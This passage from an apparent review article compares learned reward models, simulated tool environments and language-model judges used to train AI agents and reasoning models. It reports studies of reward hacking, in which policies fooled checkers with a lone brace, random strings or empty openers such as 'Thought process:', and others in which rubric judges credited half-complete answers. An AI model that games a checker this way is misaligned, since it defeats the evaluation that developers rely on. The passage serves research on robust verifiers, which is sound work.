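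Training on the learned reward alone better shows the effect of replacing tests with predictions. On SWE-bench Verified, it led to faster progress at first but weaker results later, which Shum and colleagues attribute to errors in the reward's scores. They also evaluated the trained agents on four other benchmarks: three sets of software issues and Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

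| Benchmark | Combined | SWE-RM alone | Tests alone | Weaker reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Live (Lite) | 22.4 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 12.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 35.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 | 21.0 |
| Multi-SWE-bench Mini | 20.0 | 18.8 | 18.5 | 10.0 |
| Terminal Bench | 32.5 | 31.3 | 30.0 | 15.0 |

Agents trained with SWE-RM alone as the reward scored within 1.3 points of agents trained with the tests alone on every benchmark. This is fairly good evidence that a reward model can replace the tests when it is accurate, the environment is real and training stops in time. The slower progress late in the run suggests that the gap in scores might grow with longer training.

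With the poor reward model in the last column, the agent scored 8 to 15 points lower than with the tests alone. Shum and colleagues call this model poorly calibrated, but it also had a lower AUC and was trained on only 5,000 trajectories, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of calibration. It is a different model from the one whose training run collapsed.

The experiment also doesn't show why the combined reward did best. Shum and colleagues suggest that pass-or-fail rewards carry too little information and that some tests are wrong. A learned score could help with both problems. Repeating the comparison on tasks whose tests people have checked could separate the two effects.

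### Simulated tools

Developers can also have a language model imitate the booking systems, search engines and office programs that many agents use instead of code repositories. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) does this with OpenAI's o4-mini, without training o4-mini to imitate tools. The paper's system, Simia, gives o4-mini a description of the tools, an example trajectory and the interaction so far. o4-mini generates the reply to each tool call and, at the end, labels the task as completed or not, and this label is the agent's reward.

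After fine-tuning on 30,000 simulated samples aimed at office tasks that involve two or three applications, Qwen2.5-7B scored 57.8% and 27.3% on these tasks, respectively. It was then trained with reinforcement learning on tasks that involve only one application. Reinforcement learning in the real environment raised the scores to 60.8% and 28.6%, and reinforcement learning in the simulated environment raised them to 64.7% and 34.5%.

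Surprisingly, the agent learned more from the simulated environment than from the real one. Li and colleagues suggest that the error messages explain the difference. When the agent tried to schedule a meeting at a bad time, the real environment returned a fixed failure message, while o4-mini generated one saying that the meeting overlapped with a lunch break. The agent could then correct the mistake and earn the reward. However, o4-mini also judged success in the simulated run, so the messages may not be the only cause. The test set is also small. Nearly all the percentages for two-application tasks are multiples of 1/51, which suggests that the agent trained in simulation solved only two more of these tasks than the agent trained in the real environment. On a customer-service benchmark, reinforcement learning in the simulation added less than 3 points, and Li and colleagues ran no comparison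 with the real environment.

*GTM* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to imitate more than 20,000 tools. A search agent's validation score rose from 0.328 to 0.418 when it trained on the model's simulated search results, and to 0.424 when it trained on results from a real search service. Each training step took about a sixth as long with the simulator. As in SWE-World, the simulator used the correct answer to each question to generate its results during training.

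The simulation was less reliable for a document-retrieval tool unlike any in the simulator's training data. The agent's accuracy reached 0.34 by step 40 and then collapsed. Ren and colleagues attribute the collapse to accumulating errors. When they switched to the real tool after 30 steps, the agent reached 0.41, about the same as when it trained with the real tool throughout. A simulator can therefore be useful early in training even if accuracy would collapse with longer use.

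Ren and colleagues also replaced a verifier, using a model they trained to predict whether GPU code would compile, whether it would give correct results and how fast it would run. Training an agent on these predictions was 11 times faster than training it by compiling and running the code. After 40 steps, the agent's code was correct and at least as fast as the standard version on 5% of tasks, compared with 8% for an agent trained with real execution. The predictor recognised only 71% of correct programs, which may have slowed learning, but the experiment doesn't test this.

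### Simulator errors and the rewards they produce

Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) measured simulator errors directly in *EnvSimBench*. They collected 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments, such as a task manager and a property-booking system. For each call, a language model received the tool's code and the environment's complete state, and had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the stored data. They got the correct answers by executing the code. They tested seven large models, including GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken.

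The models predicted the resulting state correctly for at least 99% of calls that changed nothing, but for only 10–23% of calls that changed something. For calls that made exactly five changes, no model was right more than 4% of the time. The models' replies were correct much more often than their predicted states. On the five-change calls, GLM-5 gave the correct reply 90% of the time but the correct state only 2% of the time.

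Some errors came from rules the models invented. One call added three wildlife observations dated more than 11 days apart. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within one minute of each other, and three other models rejected valid latitudes. DeepSeek-V3.2 also refused to mark a task as complete because it was "already completed", although the input listed it as in progress. Models also invented data. When asked to analyse one Japanese stock, DeepSeek-V3.2 reported on two and stored made-up figures for the second.

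These errors can corrupt rewards in different ways. If the simulator rejects a valid call, the agent may fail the task despite acting correctly, and training then discourages the correct action. Even a perfect judge of the final result would not remove this false negative, because it originates in the environment. If the simulator gives a plausible reply but stores an incorrect state, the error affects the reward later. Suppose the agent cancels a booking and the simulator confirms the cancellation but leaves the booking in the stored data. A program that checks the data would give the agent no reward for correct work. A language model that judges only the transcript would give the reward, but it would also reward an agent when the simulator confirms a cancellation that should have failed.

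Liu and colleagues did not train agents by reinforcement learning, so they did not measure how often such errors change a reward. Their test is also strict, because one wrong field makes the whole state wrong. About a quarter of the failures on calls with three or more changes involved values such as the current time, which no model could know without running the code. Many of these errors would not affect the outcome of a task. Still, the errors are concentrated in calls that change something, and those calls are often the ones that complete a task. A simulator's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on its worst step, which determines the guarantees in the theory of exploitable environments.

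SWE-World avoids much of this problem by keeping the files in a real file system, so the agent's edits can't disappear. But its command predictor returns only printed output, error messages and an exit code. If the agent runs a script that is supposed to rewrite a source file, the predictor's output can indicate success even though the file hasn't changed.

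## Small learned checkers for mathematics and instruction following

A mathematics problem used for training usually comes with a reference answer, so the verifier only has to check whether the policy's final answer is equivalent to it. A short program can do this with very little computation, but it rejects many correct answers, so developers add a learned model to correct the program's mistakes rather than to replace a slow verifier. The true verifier is a careful judgment of equivalence, which researchers approximate with a person or a frontier model.

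### What rule-based checkers miss

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (*From Accuracy to Robustness*, 2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's answers to problems from four training datasets. They treated GPT-4o's verdicts as correct. On a sample of 1,000 answers, GPT-4o agreed closely with two human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.93.

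When the rules accepted an answer, it was almost certainly right, with precision of about 0.99 or higher throughout. Recall was worse. The simplest checker, which mostly compares strings, accepted 86% of correct answers on average, and the two that can parse mathematical notation accepted 92–93%. One wrongly rejected answer gave an angle as 45° where the reference had π/4. Recall was lower for stronger models and harder problems, and it was only 35–58% on a collection of general science questions.

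Some of these errors can be fixed without a learned model. *Checking the Checkers* describes an audit of four configurations of common checkers, using the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these answers. In one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures.

### Rechecking the rejected answers

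Huang and colleagues built a hybrid checker that first applies rules to every answer, then uses a language model to check only the answers that the rules rejected. The model can therefore add false positives but not false negatives.

They first used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small off-the-shelf model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It was a mediocre judge of the rejected answers, with an average precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.49. But the rules had already settled most cases, so the hybrid still did well. On DeepScaleR, the problem set they used for training, its precision was 0.986 and its recall 0.968, compared with 0.995 and 0.935 for the rules alone.

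They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no KL penalty. Its best checkpoint averaged 55.0% on six mathematics benchmarks with the rules alone and 57.3% with the hybrid, but training with the hybrid took 25.7% longer. *Checking the Checkers* reports a similar gain of 2.6–2.8 points from TinyV, another 1.5-billion-parameter model that checks only rejected answers. TinyV added 6% to the time per step.

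### The fine-tuned checker

Because a better judge of the rejected answers should help more, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the same small model to reach the right verdicts. They took 1,000 problems with eight answers each, had the model judge the answers, and kept the roughly 20,000 judgments that matched GPT-4o's as training examples. Fine-tuning raised average precision on rejected answers from 0.68 to 0.73 and recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

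Training against the fine-tuned checker went worse. The policy peaked at 55.6%, barely above the result with the rules alone, and then collapsed. The table compares this checker with three others. Precision and recall are averages for answers that the rules rejected. The next column gives the share of meaningless or manipulative answers each checker accepted in a separate test, described below.

| Model added to the rules | Written reasoning | Precision / recall | Bad answers accepted | Best benchmark average | Hacked in training |
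|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 55.0 | no |
| Off-the-shelf, 1.5B | yes | 0.68 / 0.49 | 12.3% | 57.3 | no |
| The same model, fine-tuned | yes | 0.73 / 0.62 | 18.8% | 55.6 | yes |
| General-verifier, 1.5B | yes | 0.90 / 0.86 | 7.7% | 57.0 | no |
| xVerify, 3B | no | 0.90 / 0.78 | 0.4% | not reported | no |

Other groups had trained the checkers General-verifier and xVerify. General-verifier was far more accurate than the off-the-shelf model on the fixed set, but the policy trained with it did no better.

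The researchers detected the hacking by measuring the proxy gap during training. At each checkpoint, they sampled 1,000 training problems, had the policy answer them and graded the answers with GPT-4o. With the rules or the off-the-shelf model as the checker, the training reward stayed close to the reward based on GPT-4o's verdicts. With the fine-tuned checker, the training reward jumped after about 450 steps, while the GPT-4o-based reward fell steeply.

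The same thing happened on two other problem collections. On Skywork-OR1, another mathematics collection, the policy reached 55.5%, compared with 58.7% for the rules alone. On the science questions, the gap opened after about 200 steps and grew to roughly 0.2. The policy's best score there was 35.9%, slightly below its score before training.

Most of the successful exploits were either a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long string of random characters. In one example, the reference answer was 0.3 and the policy wrote only an opening brace. In its reasoning, the checker filled in the missing answer from the reference and treated the brace as the set {0.3}. It then treated a set with one element as equivalent to that element and accepted the answer.

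The fixed test set did not reveal this because it consisted of a reasoning model's ordinary attempts at the problems. On DeepScaleR, the hybrid with the fine-tuned model had a precision of 0.983 and a recall of 0.973, almost the same as with the off-the-shelf model. The two checkers differed on outputs that appeared only after training changed the policy.

### Probing checkers with meaningless answers

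Huang and colleagues tested for such weaknesses directly by submitting 13 kinds of answers, none containing a solution, for 471 problems. These included lone symbols, random text, bare assertions that the answer was correct, and imitations of system instructions.

Every checker that writes out reasoning accepted some of these answers. Models specialised in mathematics did badly even at large sizes. Qwen2.5-Math-72B accepted 12.0%, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2%. The two discriminative checkers, which give a verdict directly, accepted almost none. xVerify accepted 0.1% with 0.5 billion parameters and 0.4% with 3 billion.

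When a policy was trained with the larger xVerify model in the hybrid, the gap between the training reward and GPT-4o's verdicts stayed below 0.004 through step 550. The policy reached 21.7% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, compared with 20.4% for the policy trained with the off-the-shelf model. These results are encouraging, but they come from one run, and both discriminative checkers belong to the same family. xVerify also had different training data from the fine-tuned checker, so the absence of written reasoning may not be what protected it.

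The probing results don't predict which checkers a policy will hack. The off-the-shelf model accepted 23.6% of lone symbols and the fine-tuned model 29.5%, yet policies exploited only the fine-tuned one. Random text fooled the fine-tuned model only half as often as the off-the-shelf one, but the policy still learned to use such text. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to exploit the off-the-shelf model, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the same starting policy exploited the fine-tuned one.

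This may be partly because GRPO compares each reward with the group average. An answer that the checker accepts 30% of the time gains probability only on problems where the policy's average reward is below 0.3. The probing figures also average over several symbols, while a policy needs only one that works unusually well. A probe can therefore show that a checker has a weakness, but a low average doesn't show that the checker is safe.

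### Direct verdicts can fail too

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a similar weakness when one of their training runs collapsed. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each response with a reference answer and output YES or NO. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of openers such as "Thought process:", with no solution.

They then tried ten such responses, including a blank space and a colon, on judges across five collections of questions. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted them 80.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and Qwen2.5-7B 12.6%. These judges gave their verdicts without written reasoning, so omitting the reasoning is not enough to make a judge robust. If GPT-4o accepted some of the policy's empty answers in Huang and colleagues' experiments, the real proxy gap was larger than the one they measured.

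Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% of meaningless responses in one study and 1.2% in the other. The studies used different responses, but their different prompts may matter more. Huang and colleagues' standard prompt for untrained models leaves out the question and states that a nonsensical answer is wrong. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from their own prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to 0% on school mathematics and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder mathematics. A judge that sees the question may solve it and then compare its own answer with the reference. On general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to understand the answer, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

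This also complicates Huang and colleagues' main comparison. Their fine-tuned checker was given the question, and the off-the-shelf model it was trained from normally was not, so fine-tuning may not be the only reason the fine-tuned checker failed. But including the question doesn't always lead to hacking, since xVerify and general-verifier were also given it and were not hacked.

### Why written reasoning helped in software

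Sun and colleagues found the opposite in software. Their reward model was much more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, and the policy exploited the version that did not. The difference could come from the task, the information in the prompt, the training data or the reasoning itself.

Whether a checker needs to reason probably depends largely on the task. Comparing two short answers often takes few steps, so a model can be accurate without reasoning, as xVerify is. Predicting whether a patch passes dozens of tests requires following what the program does. Without reasoning, Sun and colleagues' model failed even on ordinary outputs. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned checker was good on ordinary outputs but failed on strange ones. Reasoning can fix failures on ordinary outputs and still leave failures on strange ones.

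Instruction following resembles software in this respect. When Peng and colleagues used QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, as the judge, their policy scored 84.5% on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. The policy scored 76.9% when the judge was Qwen2.5-72B, which is more than twice as large but is not a reasoning model. The researchers think the judge needed step-by-step reasoning because it had to check all the style and content requirements in one pass.

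Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning on robustness more directly by asking the same judges to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts. Qwen2.5-7B then accepted 40.4% of meaningless responses, up from 12.6%, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted 50.9%, down from 66.8%. The larger model's rate fell from 51.4% to 5.3% on questions from many subjects but rose from 87.6% to 95.5% on school mathematics. Reasoning combined with voting therefore had no consistent effect on robustness.

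Training data had a clearer effect. An earlier group had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 160,000 verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B. The fine-tuned model accepted only 1.1% of the meaningless responses, even though Qwen2.5-72B itself often accepts them. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples containing only the first sentence of a solution, such as a statement of what one needs to find, and labelled them all wrong. The acceptance rate fell to 0.1%, and the highest rate for any single response on any one collection fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. Agreement with human judges barely changed.

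By contrast, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their checker on a strong model's answers to 1,000 problems, and probably few of those answers were empty or random. Shum and colleagues succeeded in software with a large training set and a checker that wrote no reasoning. Both results are consistent with the idea that the amount and variety of training data matter more than whether the checker reasons. None of these studies settles the question for mathematics, because none trained otherwise identical checkers with and without reasoning and then used each to train a policy.

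### Later work on robust checkers

The later study *Checking the Checkers* tested a hardened judge in training, which Zhao and colleagues had not done with their improved checker. With the original judge, 5 of 10 runs on a mathematics collection collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. To harden it, the researchers searched for short strings that fooled the judge and fine-tuned it to reject them. This prevented all eight collapses they had seen across two collections and cut the average number of false positives in a run from 655 to 42. But the underlying weakness remained, because a new search found other strings that the hardened judges accepted 9–31% of the time.

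The same review supports Huang and colleagues' finding that a checker's accuracy on a fixed set only weakly predicts how well it works as a reward. xVerify is far more accurate than a common rule-based checker, but using it as the reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points. Accuracy does matter at the extremes. In another comparison, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

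Another approach is to give the checker tools. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model that checks a solution forwards from the premises and backwards from the proposed answer, running Python code for calculations. It doesn't need a reference answer. When choosing among 128 solutions per problem on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, it picked a correct one 79.0% of the time, compared with 55.4% for a 70-billion-parameter reward model. In these tests the checker selected solutions and gave feedback for revising them but did not supply a training reward, so the results don't show whether a policy could learn to fool it.

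### Distilling a judge for instruction following

VerIF, by Peng and colleagues, rewards instruction following with the average of two pass-or-fail scores, one from code and one from a language model that judges the requirements code cannot check.

To replace QwQ-32B as the judge, the researchers had it assess six language models' responses to complex instructions, then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 130,000 of these assessments. The table shows the results of training the same policy with each judge.

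| Benchmark | Before training | QwQ-32B | Distilled 7B | Original 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 68.4 | 84.5 | 80.0 | 77.1 |
| Multi-IF, third turn | 40.3 | 54.0 | 52.7 | 49.0 |
| SysBench | 33.2 | 54.7 | 49.5 | 42.7 |
| FollowBench | 62.0 | 68.6 | 68.8 | 62.0 |
| CFBench | 63.0 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 72.0 |

The distilled judge kept 72% of QwQ's improvement on IFEval and all of it on FollowBench. It needed one GPU instead of eight and took 120 seconds per batch instead of 180. It therefore used a twelfth of the GPU time, but each training step was only about a quarter shorter because the single GPU was still slow. More GPUs would reduce the waiting time further.

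The reward curve with the distilled judge resembled the one with QwQ. The original 7B model gave higher rewards at the start, but they grew little. Similar curves are weak evidence against hacking, because each shows a judge's scores for the policy trained against that judge. Peng and colleagues did not have QwQ or an independent judge score the outputs of the policy trained with the distilled model, which would have shown whether a proxy gap had developed. The benchmark scores rule out a general collapse, but IFEval does not test the requirements that the distilled model judged in training, because it contains only requirements that code can check.

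They did see a possible sign of hacking in another experiment. When they removed the code checks and relied on the language model alone, rewards rose higher but the policy's IFEval score was lower. They suggest a language-model judge may be easier to fit or hack.

### Learned checkers against known rules

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) used training instructions whose requirements a program can check exactly, so they could compare learned rewards with the true one. A large model turned each instruction into a checklist, a judge decided whether the response met each item, and the reward was the share of items met.

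Their policy, a 7-billion-parameter model, started at 73.9% on IFEval. Training raised this to 84.2% with a 20-billion-parameter judge, 85.0% with a 120-billion-parameter judge and 88.9% with the exact rules. The smaller judge produced about two thirds of the improvement achieved with the exact rules, and making it six times larger added less than a point. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly found that a stronger rubric judge reduced hacking but did not eliminate it.

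Shorter runs of 200 steps show that most of the remaining loss came from errors in the checklists. With the smaller judge, the policy scored 82.4% using generated checklists and 85.9% using the true list of requirements, compared with 87.2% using the exact rules. Checklist errors therefore lowered the score by about 3.5 points, and errors in the judge's verdicts lowered it by another 1.3.

This is surprising, because the judge made many errors. On the starting policy's responses, it accepted 87% of the requirements that a response had met, but also 28% of those it had violated. It did much worse when it gave one verdict on a whole response, accepting only 48% of fully correct responses and 34% of the others. Dash and colleagues attribute the advantage of checklists partly to averaging, since errors on different items tend to cancel out if they are only weakly related. The drawback is that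 an incomplete response still gets partial credit.

A judge can also be too weak to help. When a fixed copy of the starting policy served as the judge, the score was still 73.8% after 200 steps. Performance was much worse when a single model wrote the responses and judged them as it trained. An update could then raise the reward simply by making the model a more lenient judge, and its IFEval score fell to 55.1% by step 400. Dash and colleagues stabilised this version by training the model on labelled judgments and on verdicts about its own recent responses, and by penalising it for approving items in failed responses. It then reached 77.0% after 100 steps, well below what the policy achieved in longer runs with a separate judge.

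## Cheap and expensive language-model judges compared

No program can check medical advice or a legal memo the way it can check whether a reply starts with a verb, and such tasks rarely have a single reference answer. Developers therefore divide quality into a list of criteria, called a *rubric*, and ask a language model which criteria a response meets. The best affordable verifier is then a frontier model, and the substitute is a cheaper model that reads the same rubric. Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about how much a developer loses by choosing the cheaper model.

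### From marks to a reward

Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is positive for something the response should contain and negative for something it should avoid. The judge gives a mark $g_k$, which is 1 if the criterion's description fits the response and 0 if it doesn't. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI calculate the reward as

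$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

HealthBench, a public set of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, instead divides the weighted sum $\sum_k w_k g_k$ by the total positive weight. For any one task, the two scores are increasing linear functions of each other, so GRPO computes the same advantages from both.

Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with a blood thinner, and the policy writes two responses. These are the correct marks for the two responses under an invented rubric.

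| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 5 | met | met |
| Names a safer painkiller and its maximum daily dose | 4 | unmet | unmet |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | 3 | unmet | met |
| Tells the user to stop taking the blood thinner | −8 | unmet | unmet |

Response A earns (5 + 8) / 20 = 0.65 and response B earns (5 + 3 + 8) / 20 = 0.80, so GRPO gives B an advantage of +1 and A an advantage of −1. But A names another painkiller without giving the dose, and a careless judge might wrongly mark the second criterion as met. A's reward would then rise to 0.85 and the two advantages would swap. Training would reinforce the worse response even though the judge got seven of its eight marks right.

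Real rubrics are longer and real groups are larger, so one wrong mark usually matters less. But if the judge credits every response that names a painkiller without a dose, the policy may learn to leave the dose out.

### A weak and a strong judge over 450 steps

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on 12,519 medical questions and 19,806 science questions, using automatically generated rubrics. Before training, they had candidate judges mark the untrained model's responses and compared the marks with the majority vote of a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They then chose two of the judges to train the model with. The weak one, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical marks and 75.8% of science marks. The strong one, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1% in both fields. The weak judge was mostly too generous, especially in science,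 where 19.8% of its marks were false positives and 4.4% were false negatives.

The researchers also tested the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench questions, with GPT-4.1 as the grader.

| Training step | HealthBench score, weak judge | HealthBench score, strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 50 | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
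| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak judge, the score peaked at step 200 and then declined. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the policy had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although the scores they list give a loss of about a fifth. With the strong judge, the score levelled off near its peak.

The panel's marks on held-out medical questions followed a similar course. In the weak-judge run, the reward based on those marks rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450, while the reward based on GPT-4o-mini's marks was still rising near the end of training. This overoptimisation was mild, since the final policy was still clearly better than the starting one by both measures. Of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly credited between checkpoints, the share that all three panel judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%, with a similar rise for policies of 14 and 32 billion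 parameters.

The panel is also imperfect: on responses that medical and science experts had marked, its members scored between 79 and 81 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for passes and fails. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 in both fields, about the same as the panel members, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The two training judges are therefore closer together when measured against experts than their agreement with the panel suggests. Each judge also had only one run per field, so some of the difference could be chance, although medicine and science showed the same pattern.

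### What the judges wrongly credited

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a training judge credited a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. They had a language model describe why each error occurred and sorted the descriptions into three types.

In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted a response that met only part of a compound requirement, such as naming the painkiller without its dose. In 34.6%, it gave credit for something the response only implied. A response that advises caution with blood thinners might get credit for explaining the risk of bleeding. In the remaining 29.4%, the judge accepted a response that was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. It might accept a list of symptoms of an allergic reaction where the rubric asks for signs of bleeding.

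The judge's most common error was overlooking one half of a two-part criterion (32.9% of cases). The grading instructions already required the judge to reject a criterion if any part was missing, so repeating that instruction is unlikely to solve the problem. Splitting compound criteria into separate items might help, but the study did not test this.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. The policy therefore seems to have produced more and more of the loose, nearly right content that judges already tend to accept, rather than discovering an unusual trick like the single brace that fooled a mathematics checker.

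### Twelve judges and what they cost

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* reaches a more encouraging conclusion. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, some of whom ran the earlier programming experiments with randomly corrupted test results, this time used real judges with their natural errors. They screened 52 models as graders, chose 12 and used them to train Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, which took over 11,000 GPU-hours. The tasks came from HealthBench and from PRBench, a set of legal and financial questions with rubrics. The researchers evaluated the trained models by averaging scores from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

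The following results are for the 8-billion-parameter policy on HealthBench. The hard set contains only difficult questions, and the mixed set adds ordinary ones. F1 measures each judge's agreement with the three reference judges on the hard questions. The untrained policy scored 0.16 on the hard set and 0.33 on the mixed set.

| Training judge | F1 | Hard set | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
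| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Ministral 14B | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.34 |

Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model from Google, did about as well as Grok 4.20, one of the expensive candidates. Across medicine, law and finance, policies trained with Gemma scored on average 0.010 below those trained with the best judge in each comparison and achieved 95% of the available improvement. The researchers call it the balanced choice and estimate that its grading costs 98.8% less than the reference judges'. Choosing the cheapest judge that is at least 80% accurate saved 99.7%, but the resulting policies scored on average 0.027 below the best. On the mixed HealthBench set, that gap was 0.062, and the policy achieved less than half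 of the available improvement.

Grading 1,000 HealthBench responses costs 133 US dollars with Claude Opus 4.6 and 45 cents with Gemma 4 26B. A 100-step run produces 96,000 responses, which would cost roughly 12,800 dollars to judge with Claude and 43 dollars with Gemma. Part of the difference arises because the reference judges considered one criterion at a time and reasoned longer, while the training judges marked up to three criteria per call. Most of it comes from the price per token. In a screening that used the same light settings for both models, Claude still cost about 80 times as much.

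These savings don't show that a frontier judge would have trained an equally good policy, because the researchers never trained one with a reference judge. They also picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing how its policies turned out, so a developer who has to choose a judge without first doing a dozen training runs may do worse. The researchers did no controlled repeats with different random seeds, so small differences between judges mean little.

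The averages cover only the 8-billion-parameter policy, and a poor judge did more harm to the smaller ones. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the 4-billion-parameter policy's score on the mixed HealthBench set fell from 0.38 to 0.36, and the 1.7-billion-parameter policy's score fell from 0.29 to 0.26. With Gemma 4 26B, both scores improved slightly, to 0.39 and 0.32.

Some runs collapsed. With LFM2 24B as the judge, whose scores were hardly better than chance, the smallest policy's average response shrank from 808 tokens to about one. On PRBench, responses instead grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit, and by the end of training 35–96% of them were cut off. The researchers did not test specifically for reward hacking, so they can't say whether the longer responses were more useful or only scored higher.

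### Why agreement predicts so little

The Qwen3 8B judge had the same F1 as Gemma 4 26B and almost the same accuracy, 0.77 against 0.79. Yet the policies trained with Qwen3 8B ended far below their starting scores, while those trained with Gemma were among the best. The drop also occurred in the two smaller policies, which were not copies of the judge, so self-judging alone does not explain it. Plesner and colleagues could not find the cause.

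F1 has the same drawback as an AUC calculated over many tasks, because GRPO compares only responses to the same question. F1 also counts every mark equally, whereas the reward weights them. Two judges with the same overall error rate can also make different errors. Yue and Vance (2026) show how much this matters in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, using 814 training runs in which they taught models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions from memory or to abstain, with various judges supplying the reward.

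One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states. The policy trained with it refused to answer 98% of new questions of this kind, but this failure did not show in its overall accuracy or abstention rate. Changing only those twelve verdicts by hand raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%. A few wrong verdicts on the same kind of question can therefore determine what a policy learns about it, even if they barely change the judge's accuracy.

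By contrast, when a judge rewarded a single wrong answer, the policy memorised it for that question only. The benefits of a better judge were also mostly limited to the questions used in training. Even after training with the answer key or a far stronger judge, the policy was no better at choosing which new questions to answer than the untrained model was when it sampled 32 answers and abstained if they disagreed. The judge's knowledge added only about one corrected answer per hundred questions. These were short factual questions, where the policy either remembers the answer or doesn't, so a stronger judge may well teach more in tasks that depend on method or style.

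If this pattern holds for rubrics, a more expensive judge is worth its price only when it removes a systematic error. The pattern would also explain why two judges with the same F1 can train very different policies. *Judging the Judges* (2026) likewise found that the choice of judge changes the trained policy even when the rubric stays fixed, and it uses a group of judges as the reward instead of a single judge.

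### How far the two studies conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from different uses of the word "cheap". GPT-OSS-120B is the strong, comparatively expensive judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, but one of the inexpensive judges in Plesner and colleagues' study, where it cost about an eighteenth as much as Claude Opus 4.6 and four times as much as Gemma 4 26B in a screening test. Mahmoud and colleagues show that a weak judge does damage, but not that a judge must cost as much as a frontier model, since they got their better results with GPT-OSS-120B. Plesner and colleagues also found that very weak judges do damage.

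Price is a poor guide to a judge's strength. In Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the panel on about 90% of marks, while the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on only 62–68%.

Plesner and colleagues did not include GPT-4o-mini among the 52 models they screened, so it is hard to say where the weak judge would rank among theirs. The two studies also used different responses, grading procedures and references, so their accuracy figures can't be compared directly. Because of these differences, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the reference on 92% of marks in one study and 82–83% in the other. Plesner and colleagues compared each judge with each reference judge in turn, and the reference judges agreed with one another on only 84–91% of marks. A judge with 85% agreement, such as Gemma 4 31B, was therefore about as close to the reference judges as they were to each other.

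Run length is probably the main reason the two studies conflict. Plesner and colleagues evaluated their HealthBench policies at step 99 and their PRBench policies at step 49. Both studies used roughly 120 to 130 questions per step, so their step counts are comparable, though Mahmoud and colleagues sampled twice as many responses per question. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the weak and strong judges had produced equally good policies at step 50. The difference was about 0.01 at step 100 and almost 0.04 by step 450. If they had stopped at step 100, they might also have concluded that the cheaper judge was good enough.

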